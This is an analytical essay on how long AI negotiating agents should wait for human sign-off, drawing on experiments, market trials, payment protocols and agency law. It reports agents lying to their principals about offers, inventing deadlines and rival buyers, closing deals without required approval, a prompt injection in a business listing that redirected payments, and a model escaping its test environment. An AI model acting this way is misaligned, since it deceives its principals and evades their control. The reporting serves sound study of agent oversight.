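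Both sides' agents can also have limited authority. Suppose the carrier's agent has to ask before going below $2,450, and the furniture maker's agent before going above $2,400. Meeting in the middle at $2,425 would require approval from both managers. If each has a 37 percent chance of answering within 20 minutes, as in the email data, both will do so only about 14 percent of the time. Either manager could make a deal possible alone by accepting the other side's limit, but each has a reason to wait for the other to do so.

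Few experiments vary only the need for approval, and none seems to have established how much more often negotiators fail to agree when they need it. The breaks in Herbst and colleagues' experiment did not noticeably increase failures, but nobody in it could veto a deal. Related research looks at negotiators who have to answer to the people they represent. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt found in *Accountability to Constituents* (1984) that this made agreements worse for the two sides combined when they did not expect to cooperate later, and better when they did. De Dreu (2014) concludes in a review that pressure from constituents often prevents negotiators from finding agreements that benefit both sides.

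### How the other side can respond

A counterpart who learns that the agent needs approval may ask to deal with the manager directly. If she agrees, the firm loses any bargaining advantage it had from the agent's limited authority, and she has to spend time haggling. If she refuses, a carrier with other customers may end the talks.

The counterpart may also hold back its best offer. Suppose a carrier would settle for $2,400 but quotes $2,460 because it expects the manager to demand another $60 off before she approves anything. The quote is above the agent's mandate, so the agent has to ask for approval, although it could have accepted $2,400 alone. If the manager approves $2,460 without haggling, the firm pays $60 more because the carrier expected her to bargain.

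A firm can avoid this by telling its suppliers that the manager only says yes or no and never asks for a further discount. The firm has to keep to that rule, because suppliers will add the $60 again once the manager breaks it a few times.

### What an AI negotiator gains by asking

An AI agent does not get angry at a low offer, so it does not need ten minutes to calm down. It may also get the benefit of longer thinking without consulting anyone, because a firm can let the model reason for more time before each reply, which usually takes seconds or minutes. The experiments on silence tested only people, so a firm would have to check whether longer reasoning improves its own agent's deals.

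The manager may still need to cool off. A referral often reaches her just after a supplier has raised its price, when the offer is about to expire. She can avoid deciding under that pressure by setting the agent's mandate on a quiet day. The agent can also report the new terms without passing on an irritating message from the supplier, as long as it includes everything relevant to her decision.

Schelling's argument applies to AI only if the counterpart believes the limit is real. Software can enforce a price limit without exceptions, but the carrier cannot see the software, and any agent can claim to have no authority. A long record would be more convincing. A carrier that has dealt with the agent 50 times and never got more than $2,400 will probably stop asking for more. If the manager has approved higher prices several times, the carrier will learn that too.

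The gain from better information depends on what the manager knows that the agent does not. Suppose the firm gives the workshop's specifications to the agent that buys the discounted oak, and the agent can then recognise and refuse seven out of ten bad lots itself. Accepting the remaining lots without asking would be worth an average of $71 per offer, up from $50. A perfect review would still be worth $80, so asking about every lot would pay only if each offer had at least an 89 percent chance of still being open when the manager replies, up from 62.5 percent.

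A firm can find out how much its managers add by having them write down why they refused or changed a deal. If the reason was in a contract or an order system, the firm should give the agent access to that source. Some refusals will have no good reason, since people sometimes overrule sound proposals. But if a manager refused the truck because a customer had just phoned to cancel the order, the agent could not have known that without asking.

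## What has been observed when AI agents negotiate with and without sign-off?

No experiment appears to have varied how long an AI negotiator waits for approval and counted the deals it lost. Some recent studies compare agents that act alone with agents that must consult someone, and others let agents trade with no sign-off.

### Agents that need consent

In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents that had to get a simulated user's consent earned 13.7 percent more on average than agents that worked alone from written instructions. Only one side in each negotiation had a user, and both sides ran on the same model, so the gain did not come from a difference between models.

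| What the two sides negotiated | Change in payout with a user |
|---|---|
| Price of a single good | +35.8% |
| How to split $100 | +25.9% |
| An engineer's hourly rate and length of contract | +19.2% |
| Price of a bicycle | +12.4% |
| Price of a used car | +1.4% |
| How to divide food, water and firewood | +1.0% (could be chance) |
| How to divide books, hats and balls | −0.7% (could be chance) |

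A game that ran out of turns earned nothing, so these averages should already reflect any deals lost because consultations used up turns, but not deals lost to waiting.

When two sides haggle over a price or split $100, one side's gain is the other's loss. The last two games also reward finding trades, such as giving up firewood for water, and the user made no clear difference in those games. Students who called a break in Herbst and colleagues' experiment likewise seem to have taken a larger share without increasing the total.

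The pause by itself does not seem to have helped. When Pan and colleagues tested a user who gave only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared. When the user talked normally before the bargaining began and then gave only stock replies, the gain was 7.0 percent, about half the full effect. A firm might therefore get much of the benefit by having its manager brief the agent before any carrier makes an offer that can expire.

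The simulated user that advised the agent was a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Agents that also ran on Terra still gained 9.6 percent, which suggests that the adviser doesn't have to be a stronger model. If so, a second copy of the agent may provide some of the gain in seconds. Nobody has shown that a busy human manager would give equally good advice.

Having a user also led agents to misbehave in new ways. In 14.3 percent of games, agents misled or pressured their own user. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Misbehaviour towards the other side, such as inventing rival buyers, roughly doubled. The misbehaviour was not linked to better payouts, and it persisted when the user gave only stock replies.

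A manager who sees only the agent's summary could approve terms that nobody offered, or rush a decision because of a deadline that doesn't exist. Each approval request should quote the carrier's message, including the price and expiry time.

Liu found related problems in 17 models that anyone can download and run. With one model, agents asked the principal to approve an amount the other side had not offered in 27 percent of episodes. With the other 16, they did so in no more than 7 percent. Agents also made an agreement or shared a protected document without the approval they needed in 2 to 23 percent of episodes, depending on the model. Ordinary software that checked each binding step prevented nearly all the unauthorised agreements in the one model on which Liu tested it.

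In some scenarios the principal tightened the limit partway through the talks, and 13 percent of the agreements reached afterwards satisfied only the old limit. An approval that arrives after an hour could be out of date in the same way, for example if the manager approves the truck and then learns that the customer has cancelled.

False deadlines had little effect on these models. In one version of each scenario, the other side claimed its offer was about to expire but kept improving it. The share of episodes with a breach of duty rose by only one percentage point, which could be chance. The agents never faced an offer that actually expired, so it is unclear whether a real deadline would lead them to skip approval. Liu did not test the leading commercial models, which may also behave better in other respects.

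### When people overrule good proposals

Human involvement can also make agreements worse. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips with private values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one was picked at random to make the trade.

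Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI system. As an adviser, the AI suggested a move, and the player decided whether to use it. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move for the player. On every turn, players could also choose to act without the AI.

Groups earned significantly more in total only when they had access to the delegate. The AI's proposals were worth more to the group than people's own in all three games. But players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored the suggestions and went back to the cautious trades people usually make. The delegate did better because nobody altered its proposals before they reached the other players.

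The result measures the loss caused by human judgement, not by delay. An adviser whose user answered instantly would have had the same problem. For a firm, faster approvals alone might therefore not recover all the value lost to sign-off, because the manager may turn down or weaken good deals however quickly she answers.

However, the game was unusually favourable to the delegate. Zhu and colleagues fixed the value of every chip, so no player could know about a cancelled order or a supplier's bad reputation. They also chose a system they already knew outperformed people at this game. In a real purchase, a manager's objection can contain information the agent lacks, as the simulated user's advice did in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

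Pan and colleagues measured what one side earned, often at the other's expense, while Zhu and colleagues measured what the whole group earned. Players who acted without the AI also earned 21.6 percent more when others delegated to it, because they received better proposals. A firm that compares only its own results with and without sign-off would miss this effect on its suppliers.

The delegate worked best, but only 19 percent of players liked it most, while about 44 percent preferred the adviser. People may accept a poorer result to stay in control, so a firm's insistence on approving every deal is weak evidence that the approvals gain it more than they lose. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the delegate acts but the person has a short time to veto the move.

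### A week of trading without sign-off

In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic tested full delegation with real goods. Its Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Each employee had a budget of $100 and first spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without ever going back to the employees for approval, even during a bidding war.

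The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. In a survey afterwards, participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which makes the agents and had not made the market especially competitive. Outsiders trading with strangers might have been less happy.

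One man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. It had guessed his taste accurately, but asking him one question would have prevented the purchase.

Requiring people to approve every deal would not have overloaded them. Each of the 186 deals had two sides, so final approval would have meant about five decisions per person. Anthropic didn't run a version with sign-off, so nobody knows how many items would have gone to someone else while agents waited for approval. Anthropic says in a footnote to its report that it does not recommend deploying agents this way in the real world.

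Sign-off might not have caught the worst prices. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and carried out the trades from only one. In two of the copies, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, when the average price was about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

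People hardly noticed the difference between the two models' deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one of these two markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. An owner asked to approve the sale at $38 would probably have agreed, since nothing in the request would have shown that $65 was possible. A person who reviews one deal at a time can more easily notice a duplicate snowboard than a price a few dollars too low.

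An experiment on delay could also use several copies of the same market, with the same people and goods in each. In one copy, owners could have to approve each deal, and the software would wait a random time before passing on their answers. In another, the agents would decide alone. The owners could later say which of the lost deals they had wanted.

In a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. After a short chat about what they liked to read, an agent looked for another book for them on an open trading floor. Anthropic's summary does not mention any consultation with employees during trading. The company later re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

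Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could compare the agents' rankings with theirs. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61 percent of pairs of books, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. The market fell short of the best possible result mostly because the agents lacked information about people, and much less because they traded badly.

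We can use these numbers to estimate roughly when an agent should ask its owner. Suppose an agent can get either of two books, the owner wants only one of them, and the agent picks the right one 61 percent of the time. If the owner always knows which book is right, asking is better than choosing alone as long as each offer has more than a 61 percent chance of still being open when the answer comes. A longer chat beforehand would raise that threshold without putting any offer at risk.

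### The first proposal usually wins

Speed mattered far more in a market that Microsoft researchers built for *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). AI agents shopped for customers who wanted Mexican food or building contractors, and other AI agents sold for competing businesses. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. A purchase satisfied the customer only if it met every requirement, and the shopping agent was supposed to find the cheapest business that did.

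The shopping agent could search, send messages, receive proposals and pay. The larger version of the market had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, and no person approved any purchase. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, along with several smaller ones.

Given the three businesses that best matched each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But the agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality.

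The ratio of first-proposal to third-proposal choices varied a lot between models. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent of the time, a ratio of 4.5. Under some conditions, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first. These rates don't show how much better a late proposal has to be to win, and a buyer loses nothing by taking the first of three equally good offers.

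Accepting early proposals seems to have left buyers worse off. When Bansal and colleagues gave agents 100 search results instead of three, customers' outcomes worsened by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted one of the early proposals.

This habit is a serious problem for a selling agent that has to wait for approval. Suppose the furniture maker would earn $900 from a sale of desks, but its agent must ask before offering a discount, and two rivals' agents send quotes within seconds. At GPT-4.1's rates, a quote that arrives first is worth $540 on average and one that arrives third is worth $120. If waiting for the manager makes the quote arrive third, the sale would have to earn 4.5 times as much to make up for the delay, and the discount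 reduces what it earns.

In this example, the furniture maker loses the sale because the buyer's agent stops looking, even though no offer has expired. The firm's records might show only a customer who never replied. To avoid losing the sale, its agent should immediately send a price it is already allowed to offer, and ask the manager about a discount while the customer considers it.

A pause could help buyers. If the furniture maker's buying agent has to wait ten minutes for a manager, the second and third proposals have time to arrive, and the agent can send her all three. No one appears to have tested this. The firm could get the same benefit without involving the manager by telling the agent to collect proposals for one minute before choosing, similar to the frequent batch auctions proposed for stock exchanges.

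A person who approved payments might also have stopped some manipulation. In another test, one business's description included fake system instructions to choose that business. These often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send it all their payments, but Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by them or by any other trick in the study.

All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may be more likely to compare offers. A firm can test its buying agent by giving it the same three proposals several times in different orders. If the agent's choice changes with the order, the firm's suppliers have a reason to answer quickly even when a slower answer would be better for both sides.

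### What extra rounds cost

AI agents can also lose time by haggling with each other. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models acting as a buyer and a seller, who had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

The agents agreed 98.9 percent of the time. Not counting any penalty for delay, their contracts captured 95.4 percent of the greatest possible joint profit. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25. When each extra round carried a penalty, this delay lost between 21 and 34 percent of the greatest possible profit, depending on the size of the penalty.

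Liang and Xu left approval steps out of these negotiations to test the models' own bargaining. They also treat the penalty as a stress test and do not claim it measures the value of time in real supply chains. An extra round between two software agents may take seconds, which would hardly affect a truck on hold for 20 minutes.

Extra rounds make losing the deal more likely when a person has to approve them. If three rounds mean that the buying agent must ask twice instead of once, a rival could appear during either wait. With the manager who takes two hours on average to answer and the rival who takes four hours on average to appear, the chance of getting every approval before the rival appears falls from 67 to 44 percent. A manager who approves a range of acceptable terms at the first request would avoid the second wait.

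Longer negotiation was sometimes worthwhile. The strongest models took 3.25 rounds and captured 98.9 percent of the possible profit before any penalty for time, while the weakest took 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0 percent. The weakest models also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the strongest. Software that calculates the profit before an agent accepts a contract could catch these mistakes without a manager.

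The patience levels set in the agents' prompts, which both agents knew, accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how they divided the profit. A firm can therefore set its agent's patience independently of how much the firm actually loses from delay, although the best setting depended on the model and on whether the agent was buying or selling.

### Walmart's suppliers

According to Liang and Xu, Walmart has used AI agents from the software company Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers, on small contracts that buyers rarely have time to negotiate individually. They also report that Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage procurement negotiations for large buyers including Boeing and BP.

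Remko Van Hoek and colleagues reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022 that, in Walmart's first trial, Pactum's software reached agreement with 64 percent of suppliers in an average of 11 days. The trial predates today's language models, but the suppliers probably caused more of the delay than the software did. A two-hour wait for a manager's approval would lengthen an 11-day negotiation by less than 1 percent.

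The other 36 percent should not count as deals lost to delay, because some suppliers may have disliked the terms or never replied. Walmart also presumably had less to lose than a buyer whose only truck is about to leave, since a customer that already has a supplier can often keep buying under the old terms if talks fail.

Walmart limits the loss from any one bad agreement by using the agents for small contracts. It also avoids much of the trade-off between speed and review, because without the agents a human buyer might never have negotiated these contracts.

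### How people respond to many agents

There seem to be no published figures on how long managers take to answer a negotiating agent's requests. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's staff, who use agents mainly for programming and office work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 the agents employees worked with interactively were working six hours for every hour a person worked. The researchers describe human attention as the bottleneck.

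Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that waiting for a person took up 80 percent of the elapsed time in employees' sessions with Claude. At that rate, the agent would work for 12 minutes of an average hour. Halving people's response time would cut 24 minutes from that hour's work, compared with six minutes from doubling the agent's speed.

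The 80 percent covers waiting for any human input, which could include an answer to a question or the next task, so it doesn't show how long people take to approve something. A long wait also doesn't always do harm. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether it matters to the business how busy the agents are. Wilmers and colleagues found that output per person rose as employees adopted the tools, and that the company closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts.

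A truck may no longer be available by the time someone approves the deal, whereas a programming task can usually wait. Employees were also becoming harder to reach. The median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown.

Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees about half the working week. A manager in that position can read each request properly and answer late, or skim and answer quickly. The 97 percent approval rate among users of Claude Code and the rising approval rates for AI-written code, both discussed earlier, suggest that many people skim. Neither finding comes from negotiations, where a careless approval can commit the firm to a payment.

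Some employees have responded by building tools to keep track of their agents. The share of interactive Claude sessions spent on this and similar work rose from 10 to 22 percent, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A tool for negotiation would need to sort requests by when each offer expires, because a manager who answers them in order of arrival may review a quote that is valid for a month while a more urgent offer expires.

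## Does speed require giving an AI negotiator open-ended authority?

A firm could eliminate approval requests by letting its agent agree to anything the agent judges worthwhile. If slow approvals lose enough deals, competition might leave the firm little choice.

### The argument that people are too slow

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes this argument about AI in general. A tool AI only predicts or advises, and people approve and carry out every action, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern expects agent AIs to push tool AIs out of the market, although some people who worry about dangerous AI have proposed building only tools.

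The economic part of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, improving the program can at most double the overall speed. The truck is a more extreme case, because the operations manager accounted for 16 of the 17 minutes.

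Gwern adds that the person may eventually make decisions worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the person at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the person mainly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

Gwern accepts that regulation or the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the spread of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

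The essay also argues that agents learn better because they can choose which data to study and which experiments to run. That may be true, but it is no reason to let a buying agent sign contracts, because the agent could decide what to read and whom to ask for quotes without authority to pay anyone.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues instead that people could get the benefits of a general-purpose AI agent from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. One service might find carriers and another compare their prices, and neither would need a goal beyond its own job. AI would also develop new services. Drexler argues that a general agent would therefore offer "no compelling value" to justify its risks.

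Drexler concedes part of Gwern's point about speed. In missile guidance and financial trading, the side that waits for a person may lose, so AI will tend to control those actions directly. Strategic decisions are less urgent and have higher stakes, and it is often unclear what counts as a good choice. People can use AI for these decisions and still make the final choice themselves: "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options."

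Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy. Officials have spent decades revising plans that provide for an immediate counterstrike, so the slow thinking is done before a quick response is needed. Similarly, people can take their time setting a price limit for trucks, and an AI negotiator can then act quickly within it.

Drexler also suggests that a decision maker under time pressure could scan a short list of good options and choose by instinct. This works only if she is looking at the list, but the request for the truck sat unread for twelve minutes. A better list could have shortened only the four minutes after that.

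Both writers therefore expect AI to take over decisions that people can't make quickly enough. They disagree about whether the pressure to hand over decisions will extend to larger ones. Drexler expects senior people to keep those, because handing them over brings growing risks and shrinking benefits.

Companies have since built the agents that Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to business sense and user demand. It also argues that developers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

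General-purpose language models have also weakened Drexler's picture of separate systems for separate tasks, since the same model can now haggle over freight and write software. But a model with general abilities doesn't need general authority. Zhu and Cai point out that a model can reason well without having permission to act, and that a weak model can hold broad credentials. As a rule of thumb, they recommend widening an agent's scope only where there is evidence that its limits hold and that people can detect its failures and recover from them.

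### Fast is different from unlimited

If a carrier offers a truck for $2,350, an agent with a limit of $2,400 can accept within a second, as fast as an agent with unlimited authority. Waiting for approval puts the first agent at a disadvantage only when an offer is urgent, worth having and outside its mandate.

In the earlier example of 1,000 truck offers a year, the firm lost 20 of the deals outside its agent's mandate because of waiting. If each loss cost $220, as losing the truck at $2,480 would have, the total is $4,400, or about 0.2 percent of the roughly $2 million the firm spent on trucks.

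Open-ended authority would recover that money only if the agent judged offers as well as the manager does. It would also remove the limit on how much a mistake could cost. If it added a 1 percent chance each year of a $500,000 loss, the expected loss of $5,000 a year would be more than the saving.

Gwern's own example of high-frequency trading supports this distinction. Trading programs are among the fastest commercial agents, yet US brokers must keep them within preset limits. Gwern mentions Knight Capital to show that such firms can't have many people in the loop. That is right, but Knight lacked an enforced limit, which doesn't need a person to approve each order.

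Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose not to act. The proof requires the agent to have enough data to learn when to hold back. The models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested often overestimated their own accuracy. Firms limit an agent's authority partly because it may not stop when it should.

Wide authority can still be valuable for reasons other than speed. Suppose a carrier with a spare trailer offers a three-month lease at half the usual price if the agent accepts within ten minutes. A limit on truck prices doesn't cover leasing a trailer, so only an agent with very broad authority could accept. But nobody at the firm has thought about such a deal, and a fraudster would also combine an unusual bargain with a short deadline. Drexler expects surprises that demand an immediate change of strategy to be rare, though nobody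 seems to have counted how often they happen in purchasing.

### Wider limits where mistakes are cheap

Firms have several ways to save some of those 20 deals without giving the agent open-ended authority. One is to give it more freedom where a mistake would do less harm. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a simple version, in which users choose for each kind of action whether the agent may always do it, must ask first or may never do it. For example, the agent might read a calendar without asking but need approval to send an invitation.

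The firm could keep its $2,400 limit per truck but let the agent exceed it by a total of $500 a week, paying no more than $2,600 for any one truck. The agent could then book the $2,480 truck at 14:00, using $80 of the allowance. Even if the agent wasted the whole allowance every week, the firm would lose at most $26,000 a year.

This fails when the price doesn't reflect the stakes, as with the cheap oak that may be the wrong grade. The firm would also have to consider whether it can undo the purchase and whether the supplier is new. If carriers learn about the allowance, they may start routinely quoting $2,480. The firm could then use up the allowance by Wednesday, leaving none for the truck it really needs on Friday.

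### Asking before the offer arrives

An agent that watches freight prices may notice in the morning that trucks to Denver are going for about $2,480. It can immediately ask its manager for permission to pay that much. If the manager takes two hours on average to answer, at the constant rate assumed earlier, a request sent when the offer arrives has a 15 percent chance of being answered within 20 minutes. Sending the request two hours earlier raises the chance of an answer by that same point to 69 percent.

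Zhao and Li build something similar into their design. The agent consults its principal when the talks approach a limit, before they cross it. It must also collect most of the facts on a checklist before it starts bargaining. A recruiting agent that needs 70 percent of six facts about a candidate, and knows only four, has to ask another question first. By the time it starts bargaining, it may already know that the candidate hopes for a salary above its limit, and it can ask the hiring manager before any offer has a deadline.

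Anthropic's programming agent has a mode that shows the user its whole plan before it starts. The user can edit and approve the plan, then step in at any point while the agent works. Anthropic introduced this mode because people sometimes tune out repeated requests for permission.

Asking early takes up managers' time, because some of the predicted offers never come. If one in four arrives and a manager spends five minutes on each question, every approval the agent can use takes 20 minutes of the manager's time. Early approvals also go out of date, so each needs an expiry time. Asking early doesn't help with offers nobody would have predicted, such as the trailer lease.

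### Someone else to answer

A second approver can cover for a busy manager. If each person has the 37 percent chance of answering within 20 minutes found in the email data, asking two people at once raises the chance of an answer to 60 percent, and asking three raises it to 75 percent. These figures assume that the approvers are busy at different times, but all three may be away on a Friday evening or during a company meeting. Each may also leave the request for the others, so it is probably better to put one person on duty and pass the request to someone else if she hasn't opened it after five minutes.

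The stand-in may know less than the manager, which would make each review less useful. An agent that can pick its approver might also learn to pick the most lenient one, so other software should choose the approver.

Another AI model could review the offer in seconds and might well catch a wrong total or a missing document, but the principal would no longer be making the decision. Zhu and Cai also list correlated failure among the drawbacks of having several agents work together, and a reviewer built on the same model as the negotiator may miss the same errors.

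### A default when nobody answers

The principal can decide beforehand what the agent should do if no answer comes. For example, the agent might accept the oak just before the deadline but let a riskier lot lapse. In Zhao and Li's design, talks that time out end in a "stall", with no agreement. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest a veto window, in which the agent's move stands unless the person objects in time.

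Silence is weak evidence of consent, because a manager who is asleep can't object. An agent that gets credit for closing deals therefore has an incentive to send its requests at night. It might also invent a deadline for objections, as one agent did in Pan and colleagues' experiment. The principal should therefore decide what happens if nobody objects and how long people have to object, counting only the time when somebody is on duty. If most purchases go through without a response, the firm has in effect widened the agent's mandate and should ask whether it would have done so openly.

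### Paying for more time

Asking the other side for more time takes little effort, and the extra time is worth more when the agent can't accept a deal without approval. If the agent is allowed to accept the oak by itself just before the deadline when no answer has come, a one-hour window is worth about $62 and a four-hour window about $76, so the firm should pay at most $14 for the extra three hours. If the agent needs approval to accept the oak, the two windows are worth $31 and $69, and the firm could pay up to $38.

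Some sellers can't hold an offer open, even for a fee, because a truck has to leave. Extra time doesn't help if the manager never sees the approval request. Paying to hold an offer also shows the seller how much the buyer wants the goods.

### Accepting now and cancelling later

With provisional acceptance, the review comes after the agreement. Suppose the sawmill lets the furniture maker cancel within a day for $20. The agent accepts the oak immediately, and the production manager then checks it. This is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = $76, compared with $50 for accepting without any review and about $69 for asking first with a four-hour window. Asking first would be the better choice only if the fee rose above $54.

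The $76 figure depends on the manager always answering before the right to cancel runs out. If she has four hours and takes two on average, she will miss the deadline 14 percent of the time, and the firm will be stuck with some bad boards.

| Arrangement for the oak | Average value |
|---|---|
| Accept without asking | $50 |
| Ask, one-hour window, accept at the deadline if no answer comes | $62 |
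| Ask, four-hour window, let the offer lapse if no answer comes | $69 |
| Accept, with four hours to cancel for $20 | $72 |
| Ask, four-hour window, accept at the deadline if no answer comes | $76 |
| Accept, with a $20 right to cancel that the manager never misses | $76 |

Asking first and accepting at the deadline does as well as the best kind of cancellation right, as long as no other buyer can take the oak. When the rival buyer takes four hours on average to appear, asking first and letting the offer lapse is worth about $51. Provisional acceptance is still worth $72, because the sawmill has already sold the oak.

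The sawmill has to agree to this, and it can't sell the lot to anyone else while the furniture maker decides. If a cancellation costs the sawmill more than $20, it will want a higher fee or a higher price. Sellers of good oak should object less than sellers of bad oak, since this buyer cancels only bad lots. A refusal to allow any cancellation may therefore be weak evidence that the oak is bad.

AI negotiators could overuse provisional bookings. If one booked ten trucks in a second and cancelled nine an hour later, carriers would soon charge for provisional bookings or stop offering them. A firm that wants to keep the option should probably agree on terms with its regular suppliers in advance, including a limit on how many bookings it may hold at once.

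### How payment systems record a mandate

A mandate saves time only if the seller can trust it without calling the principal. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to solve this problem for purchases by AI agents. AP2 records authority in cryptographically signed digital documents, so a shop or bank can check who approved a purchase and whether anyone has altered the record.

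The launch version covered two situations. If the user is present, the agent fills a basket, and the user checks the items and the total and signs. If the user will be away, they sign a set of conditions beforehand, such as a maximum price and an expiry time, and the agent may complete the purchase once an offer meets them. Google's example was buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale. AP2's *Agent Authorization* specification still has the user sign before the agent buys.

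The conditions in the launch version could also specify particular shops or products, require that the purchase be refundable, or require the user to confirm the final basket. Requiring refundable goods limits the agent to deals that can be undone. The shop also signs the basket, which guarantees the price for a limited time, so both sides know how long the offer is open.

Signed conditions can still be unwise. A user who signs "a good oak table under $800" leaves the agent to decide what counts as good. The shop could also send an unclear request back to the user, which reintroduces the wait. And if a seller can see the user's maximum price, it has little reason to charge less. Revealing the maximum matters more when negotiating for a truck than when buying a concert ticket with a printed price.

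### When an agent exceeds its limits

Suppose the buying agent accepts the truck at $2,480 without asking. If it were a human employee, the *Restatement of Agency* would distinguish between what the firm had told the employee and what the firm had led the carrier to believe. An employee with a private limit of $2,400 has no *actual authority* to pay more. But if the firm has let this employee book 50 trucks and has paid for all of them, the carrier can reasonably assume that the next booking is authorized too. This gives the employee *apparent authority*, and the firm has to pay. The firm is not bound if the carrier knew about the limit.

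The firm can also approve the booking afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. The contract then counts as if the employee had authority from the start. But ratification comes too late if the carrier has already withdrawn, or if circumstances have changed so much that holding the carrier to the deal would be unfair. Under UNIDROIT's rules, the carrier can set a reasonable time limit for ratification, and it can pull out before the firm ratifies if it neither knew nor should have known that authority was missing. An agent therefore can't reliably hold a truck by accepting first and seeking its manager's approval afterwards.

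Software is not an agent in law, so these rules apply to it only by analogy. Courts have reached similar results by treating the software's actions as the firm's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

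A trade made by software can be binding even at an absurd price. In 2017 a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine cut off the price data that traders' software relied on. A trading firm called B2C2 had programmed its software to quote an extreme fallback price in such cases, and the exchange's own system bought at that price, about 250 times the market rate, for other customers. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that it had no right to. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer had known and intended, because software has no knowledge or intentions of its own.

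A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the firm they represent. An AI negotiator has no money, so the firm bears the loss unless its contract with the software's supplier covers it. This is another reason to have separate software enforce the limit, since a model that can escape a test environment might also get around an instruction.

### What the law lets a buyer cancel

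Some buyers already have a right to cancel, but most of these rights cover only consumers. In the European Union, a consumer who buys online generally has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. For goods, the period starts on delivery, and the consumer may have to pay to return them. Since June 2026, sellers have had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites, which an AI agent could presumably use for its owner.

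The exceptions include several of the cases where waiting does the most harm. Consumers can't withdraw from a contract for goods made to their own specifications or for goods whose price follows the financial markets. They also can't withdraw from a contract for a hotel room, car hire or the transport of goods if it sets a date, so even a private person who booked the truck to Denver would have no right to cancel it.

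American law is narrower. The Federal Trade Commission's cooling-off rule gives consumers three business days to cancel certain sales made at their home or at a temporary location such as a hotel room or a fair. It doesn't cover purchases made entirely online.

The furniture maker is a business, so none of these rights helps it. It can generally reject boards that don't match the seller's description, but not boards that match it and don't suit the workshop. It has to negotiate for any right to change its mind.

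### Is a lost deal an acceptable price for control?

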